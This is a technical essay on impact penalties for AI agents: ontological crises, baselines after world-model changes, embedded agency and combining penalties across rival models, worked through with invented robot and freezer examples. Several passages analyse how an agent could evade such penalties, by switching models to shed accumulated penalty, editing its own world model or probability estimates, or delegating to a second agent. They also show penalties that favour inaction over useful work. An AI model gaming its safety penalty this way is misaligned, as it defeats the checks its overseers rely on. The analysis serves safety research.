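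De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a closely related problem, in which an agent's goal refers to a model that the agent later replaces. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent moves to a quantum model that contains no atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His method uses a utility function, which gives each state a number for how good it is, and it has five steps:

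1. Write the old and new models as finite state models. Each has a finite set of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. When the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state with probabilities given by a matrix T^x. It then produces a sensor reading with probabilities given by a matrix A. Both models use the same actions and sensor readings.
2. Introduce two maps between the models. φ gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state it might correspond to. φ⁻¹ does the same from old states to new ones, and it need not be an exact inverse of φ.
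3. Use each model to imitate the other. To predict an action in the new model, translate the new state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should produce the right sensor readings.
4. Choose the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.
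5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the total mismatch is

Σ_x D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is 0 when the two sets are identical. De Blanc sums it over all the states of the model.

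He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five squares. A simple search program started from random maps, improved them in small steps, and reached several different answers over ten runs. In the best run, φ matched the ends with the ends and divided the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares. The translated utility was 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else, as we would expect.

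De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The total mismatch also depends only on predictions. This matters for a penalty because the total gives no reason to distinguish two states that behave alike and look alike to the agent's sensors, no matter how much people value the difference.

### Translating a state instead

After the world model is replaced, the program can find the utility of a new state by translating that state back into the old model and looking up its value, which gives one number for each new state. A baseline is a state, so the program has to translate it in the other direction, from the old model into the new one, using φ⁻¹. The result is a probability distribution over states in the new model.

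Suppose that the baseline in the corridor example was the agent standing on the second square from the left. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ gives a probability of 0.715 that this is the second of the new model's five squares, 0.270 that it is the third and 0.014 that it is the first. Translating this back into the old model gives the original square with a probability of only about 0.85. De Blanc takes this as a sign that the maps nearly preserve the information. That is good enough for a utility function that depends only on the right end, but it means that part of a recorded baseline is lost.

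The natural penalty is the average over the possible baselines:

d = Σ_i p_i · d(s_t; s'_i)

Here s'_i is a new state that might be the old baseline, and p_i is its probability under φ⁻¹. In the corridor, the agent can walk between any two squares, so undiscounted unreachability is 0 whichever square the baseline was. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has stayed on the second square gets a penalty of about 0.03 for not being on one of the neighbouring squares. The error is small because the agent can reach all the squares that the map confuses.

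### A split and a merger

The error can be much larger when the agent can't get from one possible baseline to another. Two invented examples show how, both with a household robot that looks after a jar of seed. The robot uses the starting-state baseline and undiscounted unreachability, so its penalty is 0 if it can reach the baseline and 1 if it can't.

In the first example, the old model has a single state for the jar, and the new model distinguishes three varieties of seed. The map gives these probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and no variety can turn into another. The jar has held the first variety all along, and the robot has never touched it. Its penalty is

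0.5 · 0 + 0.3 · 1 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.5

If the jar had held the third variety, the penalty would have been 0.8. The robot receives the penalty because its old record was less detailed than its new model.

A constant penalty doesn't affect the robot's choices by itself, but it reduces how much further the penalty can rise. If the robot now grinds the seed into flour, the penalty rises only from 0.5 to 1, so the seed has half the protection it had before the model changed. For the third variety, the penalty rises by only 0.2.

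The split can also cause interference. Suppose the robot can exchange any variety for any other in one step and the penalty uses a discount factor of 0.9. The penalty at every step is then 0.08 for keeping the third variety and 0.05 for keeping the first, so the robot has a reason to replace its owner's seed with the most probable variety in the map.

In the second example, the old model distinguishes living seed from seed that heat has killed. The new model classifies seed by weight and appearance. It has one state for both kinds, since the robot never plants anything and the two kinds look the same to its camera. The robot then moves a jar of living seed next to the stove, and the seed dies. In the old model, the robot could no longer reach the baseline, so the penalty would be 1. In the new model, the baseline and the current state are both "jar of seed", so the penalty is 0.

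De Blanc's total could give some warning of this, because no pair of maps can recover whether the seed was alive, so the terms that use the new model to predict the old one never reach zero. If those terms stay large, a program could treat that as a sign that the new model has dropped something.

### Four remedies and what they cost

There are at least four alternatives to translating the baseline forwards. The table shows the penalties they give in the two examples, assuming that φ gives the merged state an even chance of being living or dead seed.

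| Method | Split, robot idle | Merger, robot idle | Merger, seed killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the baseline forwards | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the old ontology for the penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translate the current state backwards | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rebuild the baseline from stored observations | 0 if they show the variety, 0.5 if not | 0 | 0 |
| Restart the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Keeping the old ontology** means running two models. The agent plans with the new one, while the penalty program still uses the old one to describe both the baseline and the present. This gives the right penalty in all three cases, but it misses any loss that only the new model can describe. For example, the robot could swap one variety of seed for another without a penalty.

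The old model may also contain things that don't exist. In a comment on Alex Turner's post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), John Wentworth describes people who believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. He asks which real-world actions would preserve the ability to make ghosts happy. The same question arises for a penalty that keeps a mistaken ontology. The old model also has to keep reading the agent's sensors, and de Blanc leaves open what to do when someone replaces the sensors.

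Translating the current state back into the old model uses φ, the map that de Blanc built for utility functions. Only the new model has to process the sensor data. All three varieties translate to "jar of seed", so the idle robot gets no penalty after the split. But the merged state translates to a half chance of dead seed, so the idle robot gets a penalty of 0.5, and killing the seed does not increase it. Translation in either direction requires guessing when it goes from a coarser description to a finer one. A real change of model probably splits some states and merges others, so neither direction is safe for the whole baseline.

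**Storing raw observations** means keeping the original camera images and other sensor readings and using each new model to interpret them. The snapshots that software agents save work this way, since a later program can reread the same files. If an old photograph shows enough detail to identify the seed, the baseline becomes the first variety with certainty and the idle robot gets no penalty. A record of later events can also help, because if nobody has touched the jar, it must still hold the variety it held at the start. But observations contain only what the sensors could detect at the time. They also don't help with a merger, since the new model has no separate states to represent the missing distinction.

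De Blanc considers defining the agent's goal entirely in terms of its observations. The set of possible sensor readings doesn't change when the model does, so such an agent never has an ontological crisis. He rejects this because designers care about the world rather than the readings, which an agent might manipulate. This objection applies less to stored observations, as long as the program treats them as evidence about an earlier state of the world, but the agent must still be unable to edit them.

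**Restarting the baseline** means describing the present in the new ontology and counting losses from there. This needs no map from the old ontology to the new one, but it stops counting everything the agent lost before the change. Suppose a robot has broken a vase and gets a penalty of 0.5 at every step, with 100 steps left. If it adopts a new model now, it avoids a penalty of 50, so it has a reason to change models whether or not the new one is better. After the change, the penalty also gives it no reason to repair earlier damage that it could still repair.

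A program could combine two of these methods by keeping the old baseline in the old ontology and recording a second baseline in the new ontology. Earlier losses would still count, and so would any later loss that only the new model can describe. But after ten changes of model, the program would have to compute eleven penalties, and some would protect distinctions that nobody has needed in years.

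### Coarse descriptions and long lists of measurements

A designer can also try to choose a description that is unlikely to need replacing. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* proposes an approach called "twenty billion questions", which sorts possible worlds by a long list of measurable quantities. Examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers. Two worlds that agree on the whole list count as the same world, so the position of individual atoms makes no difference.

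The penalty compares how likely each set of answers is with and without the AI:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

V_w is the list of values in world w, X means the AI is on, and ¬X means it is off. Suppose the list holds only the answer to one yes-or-no question, whether the stock exchange closes above a certain level, and the AI raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 80%. The penalty is then 0.3.

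Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of such quantities and don't expect any one of them to matter much. An AI that gained great power would disturb some of them, and the more there are, the harder it is to find a plan that disturbs none. An extremely powerful AI could set every quantity to whatever value it wanted, so the list has to stop the AI before it becomes that powerful.

However, the formula doesn't work well with long lists. Thirty independent yes-or-no questions with even odds have about a billion possible sets of answers, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI makes the answer to one question certain, no set's probability changes by more than one in a billion, so R is almost 0. Comparing the probabilities question by question would give 0.5. The paper mentions that softer versions of the maximum might also work, and one seems necessary for long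 lists.

The list has an advantage when the ontology changes, because its items don't need exact meanings. The closing numbers of the stock exchange could be whatever signal comes out of a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing, but the list would still sort worlds the same way whether the AI is on or off, which is all the comparison requires. The wire would have to be identifiable in a new model, but the model wouldn't need a concept of stock exchanges.

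Lindner and colleagues reply that an advanced system may change its own features to predict better. This applies most directly to descriptions that the agent chooses. If the designers fix the list of quantities and keep it outside the agent, the agent can change its other features but must still predict those quantities. This amounts to keeping the old ontology for the penalty, so anything missing from the list is unprotected.

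A fixed list may still not be enough, because the agent estimates the probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein ask what happens if the AI modifies its own probability module. They consider the argument that an AI committed to low impact should make sure its later versions are too, but don't find it fully reassuring. If the designers defined the penalty carelessly, even a change in how the AI processes its inputs could change what the penalty means. Naiff and Goel avoid the question by assuming that the agent doesn't tamper with its own world model.

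Someone also has to choose what goes on the list. Naiff and Goel show why a list of large physical objects would be a bad choice. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

### How much a penalty has to know about what things mean

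Researchers disagree about whether a designer can make that choice without information about human preferences. The spilled bucket of water that Krakovna recalled comes from *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019), in which a robot's fastest route involves kicking the bucket into a pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the kick by refilling the bucket. If they need that exact balance for an industrial process, undoing the kick is difficult. If the water is the last bathwater of somebody's late husband, the loss is permanent.

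These are three ontologies for the same bucket, and Armstrong argues that only human preferences determine which one to use. Always avoiding the bucket doesn't solve the problem, because almost every action does irreversible damage according to some possible goal. An agent that avoided all such damage would do nothing.

Turner disagreed in the comments. When an agent can't observe the full state of the world, the attainable utility penalty uses auxiliary goals defined over sensor readings, and he thinks this removes any need to consider molecules or ontologies. Krakovna replied that changing the description leaves the penalty unaffected only if both descriptions are consistent with the true human reward. Without information about that reward, a measure may use a description that isn't consistent with it, and could then give the same penalty for kicking the valuable bucket and the worthless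 one.

The jar of seed shows a further difficulty with goals based on sensor readings, such as seeing a green shoot. That goal becomes impossible when the seed dies, but the robot is penalized only if its world model predicts that dead seed won't sprout. Changing the model changes the estimates of how well the agent could achieve the goals, even though the goals stay the same.

Another commenter, Michael Cohen, thought that attainable utility might handle the bucket case roughly correctly without knowing any preferences. If the salt mixture is expensive to recreate, losing it sets back every goal that needs it by about that cost, so the penalty is higher than for a cheap mixture. This could work for the industrial water, which is useful for many things, but it wouldn't work for the bathwater, which matters to one person for a reason unrelated to its uses.

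The same dispute arose over the red-light example, in which Armstrong contrasted a pedestrian with a pigeon and Krakovna answered that killing the pedestrian removes more options. In the discussion under Krakovna's post, Koen Holtman, who has also worked on penalties for lost options, imagined an agent that has to drive over one human, several pigeons or several cats. He doubted that tuning the constants in a count of lost options could reproduce people's views about what these lives are worth.

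Some arithmetic supports his doubt. Suppose that a model records only whether each person and each pigeon on the road is alive, and that death is permanent. Killing any one of them makes half of all the states unreachable, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for either a person or a pigeon. Killing two pigeons makes three quarters of the states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.75, more than for killing one person.

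Krakovna's answer works if the model describes people in more detail. If it distinguishes 99 things that a living person might be doing, killing the person rules out 99% of the states, so the penalty is 0.99, compared with 0.75 for killing two pigeons. But killing seven pigeons would bring a penalty of 0.992. The ranking of these penalties depends on how finely the ontology describes each animal, so a new world model could reverse it even if nothing on the road changed.

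Krakovna then clarified that penalties may need some information about what things mean. She would like to use as little of it as possible, and thinks agents could learn much of it without being told, for example by observing how people have arranged the world. In the bucket discussion, she and Armstrong agreed that a penalty needs some information about human preferences, but far less than a full account of human values.

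Turner's answer depends on the purpose of the penalty. He expects that a clean way to stop very capable agents from seizing power would need no information about meaning. He agrees that fully preventing ordinary side effects, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons, does require such information, partly because some losses are too far away to affect the agent's own options. An agent could break a vase on the other side of the planet without losing any ability it might want to use.

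Holtman agreed that preventing power-seeking should need less information, but he argued that a baseline contains more information than it seems to. A rule that the world should not differ too much from how it is now encodes a great deal of meaning when it applies to the real world rather than a toy one.

Kaj Sotala, commenting on Turner's post, gives a historical example of people handling such a split. American law used to hold that a landowner also owned everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Aeroplanes split this category into many, because the law now had to say at which heights the owner was still in control. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala guesses the reasoning was that a plane flying high enough does the owner no harm, and that flying would be nearly impossible if pilots needed permission from everyone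 below. That reasoning depends on knowing why people wanted to own land. De Blanc's maps couldn't have supplied that knowledge, because they compare only the two models' predictions.

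## When rival world models disagree about what inaction would bring

Often the evidence fits several world models, and an agent has to act before it knows which is right. An inaction baseline is a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing, so an agent with two models can have two baselines.

In this invented example, a laboratory freezer holds 100 irreplaceable tissue samples, and an agent controls the cooling. Each usable sample counts as one option. Model A predicts that the main compressor will keep running, so all 100 samples will stay frozen if the agent does nothing. Model B predicts that the compressor is about to weaken and will then cool only the 60 samples nearest to it. The agent can take action x, which permanently switches to a backup unit. Under both models, the backup unit keeps those 60 samples and 10 others frozen, and the remaining 30 thaw.

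### Three kinds of disagreement

Models A and B disagree about what follows from the no-op. More evidence could settle this, such as a reading from a pressure gauge.

Models can also disagree about which action is the no-op. Suppose a sample freezer's controller returns to its factory setting, which is too warm, after an hour without commands. Doing nothing could mean sending no commands or renewing the current setting every hour. If the agent lets the setting lapse, it gets no penalty under the first definition and a penalty for every spoiled sample under the second. The designer has to choose the default, because measurements can't settle which definition to use.

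The remaining disagreement is about where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Suppose the agent wrote a script last week that clears ice from the freezer every night. If a model treats the script as part of the agent, the script stops in the inaction baseline and ice builds up, while if a model treats it as part of the surroundings, it keeps running. Two models can contain the same physical facts about the freezer and still give different baselines.

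The boundary between agent and environment can change the deviation measure too. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) considers a step that processes observations before the agent uses them. A designer can treat this step as part of the environment or as part of the agent, and the choice generally affects the best achievable reward, which is used to calculate attainable utility. Suppose the freezer's camera records in colour, but a program turns the images grey before the agent sees them. An auxiliary goal, sorting samples by label colour, is worth 10 with colour images and 5 with grey ones. If the program is part of the environment, the goal is worth 5 whether or not the labels fade. If it is part of the agent, fading labels reduce the value from 10 to 5, and the agent is penalised for letting them fade.

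An agent could also exploit the boundary by building a second agent and leaving it to act alone, a case Naiff and Goel describe. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure only what the original agent could achieve, so the second agent's powers don't count as a gain. The agent could get a similar result by persuading a person to act for it. Building a second agent doesn't avoid a penalty for lost abilities in the same way, because the original agent still has to keep its own abilities. Measures that describe the world instead of the agent's abilities, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of quantities, don't depend on this boundary.

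### Why an agent inside its world has no ready-made baseline

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the boundary problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game that turns his button presses into pictures. He is not part of the game, so he can ask what any press would do. Emmy is part of the world she wants to change. Her choice is a fact about that world, and she will make only one choice, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would have followed from another.

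The formulas for inaction baselines treat the agent like Alexei, as if someone could put a no-op into the world from outside.

An agent like Emmy could try conditional probability instead. The probability of an outcome O given an action a is

P(O | a) = P(O and a) / P(a)

If the agent knows that it won't take action a, both numbers on the right are 0, and 0/0 is undefined. So an agent that is certain it will switch to the backup unit can't calculate what would happen if it did nothing.

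Logic brings a stranger problem, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it proves that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument has three steps:

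1. Suppose that a proof of P exists and the agent has time to find it. The agent then takes the $5.
2. P is now true. The agent does get $5, and the part about the $10 is true because the agent doesn't take it. In logic, a false condition implies anything.
3. So a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, whenever a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can also prove P itself. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

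Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent undervalues the $10 because it doesn't take it, and since it never takes the $10, it never gets evidence that its valuation is wrong.

The same error in a baseline would lower the agent's penalty. Suppose the agent always uses the backup unit and wrongly predicts that every sample would spoil if it did nothing. Its baseline is then a freezer full of spoiled samples, so a truncated penalty is 0 whatever it does. Because it never tries doing nothing, it doesn't find out that the baseline is wrong.

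Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own actions gives the 0/0 a value, but not necessarily a sensible one. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, so it associates the right path with being insane. Similarly, if an agent stands still only when it malfunctions, its inaction baseline would describe what happens when it malfunctions. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison could likewise turn into a comparison with a power cut.

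Another option is to make the agent occasionally take every action, including the no-op, at moments it can't predict. It can then learn from experience what a no-op does, but only when the no-op is unexpected. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, who might go unpunished for a single unpredictable theft but won't be hired if the interviewer can tell that they steal as a matter of policy. Similarly, laboratory staff might cover for the agent if it misses one check, but not if it stops checking altogether. Random no-ops therefore suit the stepwise baseline, which involves one skipped action, better than the initial inaction baseline, which involves a long absence.

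In practice a separate program could calculate the penalty, using a function I(s) that the designers wrote. That program would be outside the agent, as we are when we read about the two bills. But Demski and Garrabrant note that describing a problem from outside already divides the world into an agent and everything else. The designers would still have to decide whether the ice-clearing script belongs to the agent.

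More recent theory tries to do without this division. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, stands outside its world as Alexei does. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study Joint AIXI, a variant with a single probability distribution over its actions and observations, and prove that it has failures of its own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also uses hypotheses that describe the agent and environment jointly. It notes that Joint AIXI can't learn some sequences chosen by an adversary, and it constructs a different class of models to avoid such problems. A joint model has to predict the no-op like any other event, so an agent that rarely takes the no-op has little evidence about its baseline.

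### Combining two models

The rest of this section leaves those difficulties aside and assumes that models A and B each make a definite prediction about inaction. These are the truncated penalties in the freezer example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples left after the no-op | 100 | 60 |
| Samples left after x | 70 | 70 |
| Inaction baseline: penalty for the no-op | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction baseline: penalty for x | 0.30 | 0 |
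| Starting-state baseline: penalty for the no-op | 0 | 0.40 |
| Starting-state baseline: penalty for x | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Let p be the probability the agent gives to model B being right. The agent can turn the two columns into a decision in at least three ways.

A credence-weighted average multiplies each model's penalty by that model's probability and adds the results. With the inaction baseline, the penalty is 0.30(1 − p) for x and 0 for the no-op. With the starting-state baseline, it is 0.30 for x and 0.40p for the no-op, so the agent prefers x once p is above 0.75. *Be Considerate* (2021) uses a similar average with a starting-state baseline, but over possible value functions instead of world models. It leaves other baselines to future work.

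**The worst-case rule** uses the highest penalty under any model. Naiff and Goel suggest it for people who disagree about what counts as a large impact, so that an act is impactful if it is impactful to anyone. Applied to models with the inaction baseline, the rule gives x a penalty of 0.30 and the no-op 0. With the starting state as the baseline, the penalties are 0.30 for x and 0.40 for the no-op, so the agent prefers x even if it assigns model B only a tiny probability.

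A veto rules out any action whose penalty exceeds a limit under at least one model. With the inaction baseline and a limit of 0.25, the agent can't choose x but can always choose the no-op. With the starting state as the baseline, the same limit rules out both x and the no-op, and a limit of 0.35 rules out only the no-op.

With an inaction baseline, the no-op is compared with itself under every model, so its penalty is always 0. None of these rules therefore counts against it, whether the rule averages the penalties, takes the largest, or sets a limit on them. The initial inaction baseline is a partial exception, because once the agent has acted, stopping is no longer the same as never having acted.

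The penalty favours doing nothing even when the agent expects that to lose more samples than x would. If p is 0.9, doing nothing leaves 64 samples on average and x leaves 70, but x still gets a penalty of 0.03.

The agent could also average the predictions before making the comparison, as Marklund and colleagues do with their baseline value. At p = 0.5, the average inaction outcome is 80 samples, so the penalty for x is 0.10 instead of 0.15. Above p = 0.75, x has no penalty, but neither does the no-op, so the penalty still gives no reason to prefer x.

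The inaction baseline also gives the agent no reason to find out which model is right. Suppose the agent could read the pressure gauge before choosing. With the starting-state baseline and p at 0.5, its best choice without the gauge is the no-op, which has an average penalty of 0.20. With the gauge, it can choose the no-op if A is right and x if B is right, which averages 0.15, so the reading is worth 0.05. With the inaction baseline, the agent can already get a penalty of 0 by doing nothing, so the reading is worth nothing unless the task reward depends on it.

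A weighted average also gives an agent that wants to act a reason to be pessimistic about inaction. If its credence in B rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the penalty for x falls from 0.15 to 0.03. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect evidence to move them in a direction it has chosen, but an agent that can edit its own model could raise p directly. Naiff and Goel worry about this kind of tampering, and think the incentive for it is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a convenient world model also helps the agent achieve its goals in the real world. A worst-case rule is less vulnerable, since the penalty for x stays at 0.30 until the agent has discarded model A entirely.

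### Using the same model for both sides

The no-op gets a penalty of 0 because each model supplies both the outcome and the baseline. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, argue for this pairing in a different setting. They consider a company or hospital that already has a policy and wants to improve on it using an inaccurate model. They take a set of models that might be right and choose the policy π that maximises

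min_ξ (ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ))

Here ξ is one of the possible models, π_B is the existing policy, and ρ is the total reward a policy would earn. The existing policy scores 0 under every model, so if the true model is in the set, the chosen policy can't do worse than the existing one.

They contrast this with a test that compares the new policy's worst result under any model with the existing policy's best result under any model. Even the existing policy can fail that test. In the freezer, the no-op keeps 60 samples at worst and 100 at best, so it would count as 40 samples worse than itself. The test would favour x, but only by using a prediction from A to judge an outcome from B. If B is right, doing nothing could not have kept 100 samples.

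Their method falls back on the existing policy wherever the models are too uncertain to guarantee an improvement. That is sensible if the policy already runs a hospital tolerably well. If the default is inaction, the method falls back on doing nothing, however bad that might be. They also observe that the data often comes from running the existing policy, so its results are comparatively well known. But an agent that is usually active has little data about what happens when it does nothing.

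Petrik and colleagues also show that choosing at random can help. In their example, one action improves on the existing policy by 1 under one model and by 0 under another, and a second action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives an average improvement of 0.5 under both models. That guarantee is less useful for irreplaceable samples, because it is an average over many imaginary tosses and the agent makes only one.

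### Penalties that don't share a scale

Combining penalties was easy in the freezer example because both models count the same 100 samples, but models with different ontologies may not count the same things.

The measured loss from the same accident can depend on how finely a model divides the options. Suppose one model has four options and the accident removes one of them. The loss is 1/4, or 0.25. A finer model splits the lost option into ten and leaves the other three unchanged. It has 13 options, of which the accident removes 10, so the loss is 10/13, or about 0.77. If the finer model had instead split one of the surviving options into ten, the loss would be 1/13, or about 0.08.

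If the designer gives the first two models equal credence, the average penalty is 0.51, but they can't say what one unit of it means. Using the worst case gives a penalty of 0.77, and in effect the model that describes the loss in the most detail sets the penalty. A veto on penalties above 0.5 would rule out the accident under one model and allow it under the other.

Credences may not make sense here, because they assume that only one model is right, and a coarse model and a fine one can both describe the same freezer correctly. Demski and Garrabrant point out that models at different levels don't line up perfectly. A contradiction between two models may be harmless, because a coarse model is only an approximation, or it may mean that one of them needs revising. Demski and Garrabrant also observe that the things people value, such as tables and chairs, seem to exist only in high-level models.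 This suggests counting options at that level and using the finer model only to predict what happens to them.

Normalisation, which means rescaling the penalties so that they can be compared, helps only in part:

- **Dividing by the number of states.** Relative reachability already does this. It keeps every penalty between 0 and 1, but as the example shows, two numbers between 0 and 1 can still be in different units.
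- **Dividing by the value of inaction.** The attainable utility penalty already does this, but each model then divides by its own prediction. If each sample is a goal worth 1, an action that loses six samples costs 6/100, or 0.06, under A and 6/60, or 0.10, under B. If a third model predicted that inaction would leave nothing, the agent would have to divide by 0.
- **Giving every model's worst action a penalty of 1.** If the worst action loses one sample under one model and 90 under another, both losses then count as 1. A terrible action that the agent would never take can also shrink the penalties for all the others.
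- **Weighting the options.** The weights that Krakovna and colleagues suggest for human preferences could also correct for a split. If each of the ten new options gets a weight of 1/40, the accident costs 0.25 in the finer model too. This requires knowing which new options came from which old one, the same translation problem that arises when an agent replaces its model. It also gives no weight to an option that only one model recognises.

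*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* doesn't need to interpret the units of a single score. It accepts arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts a penalty weight to give a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. But one overall weight can't correct two models whose scores are in different units, because it multiplies both by the same number. The method also learns from bad outcomes, and by then the thawed samples can't be frozen again.

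### Hedging over baselines as well as models

If no single baseline is reliable, a designer might use several at once. In the freezer example, two baselines and two models give four penalties for each action. The largest is 0.40 for the no-op and 0.30 for x, so an agent that minimizes the largest penalty switches to the backup unit, which keeps 70 samples if B is right. The agent switches even when it considers B very unlikely, and if A is right, the switch needlessly loses 30 samples.

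An average is less sensitive to unlikely models. Let w be the weight on the starting-state baseline, with the rest on the inaction baseline. The agent then prefers x when

p > 3/(3 + w)

With all the weight on the starting state, the threshold is 0.75, as before. With equal weights it is about 0.86, and with no weight on the starting state the agent never prefers x. The weights therefore determine how bad inaction has to look before the agent acts, and evidence about the freezer cannot show what they should be.

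Hedging over the two inaction baselines can also help. In the red-light example, with a truncated penalty and a penalty weight of 1, the stepwise baseline gave a total of 10 for driving through the light and 9 for stopping. If the agent instead gets the higher of the stepwise and initial inaction penalties at each step, the penalty for driving through rises by at least 10 once the car hits the pedestrian, so the total is at most 0. Stopping still totals 9 and staying at A totals 0, so the agent sets off, stops at the light and drives on when the pedestrian has crossed.

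But taking the worst case also reproduces each baseline's faults. In the sushi restaurant, truncated penalties against inaction are 0 whatever happens to the dish, so the starting-state penalties lead the agent to take it. On the conveyor belt, with a discounted absolute penalty, the agent puts the vase back because the repeated penalty from the initial inaction baseline outweighs the small one that the stepwise baseline adds for doing so.

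If every pair of model and baseline can veto an action, the agent may have no permitted actions left. In the freezer example, a limit of 0.25 rules out both x and the no-op. A designer would probably exempt the no-op from the veto, since an agent with no permitted action does nothing anyway. The agent then does nothing, and if B is right, it loses 40 samples, whereas x would have lost 30.

The more models the agent considers, the more often it rejects useful actions. Suppose each model has an independent 5% chance of giving a useful action a penalty above the limit. The action then has about a 60% chance of passing with 10 models, 8% with 50, and 0.6% with 100. A single very detailed model can be enough to block an action. In the earlier weather example, crossing a room had a truncated penalty of 0.25 because it changed which outdoor plans would be possible a month later. With a limit of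 0.20, that model alone would stop the robot from crossing, even if all the others predicted no harm.

The designer could ignore models below a credence threshold, such as 1%. This would stop far-fetched models from blocking everything, but it would also remove a warning about the compressor if the agent gave model B a credence of 0.9%. Petrik and colleagues instead include only models whose predictions lie within a measured error of the estimated model's. The set shrinks as data accumulates, so this method works best for actions the agent takes often.

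When every action exceeds the limit, the agent could also ask a person, but it would still need a default until the person answers. If that default is the no-op and the compressor weakens before the answer arrives, the agent loses the same 40 samples it would have lost by never asking.
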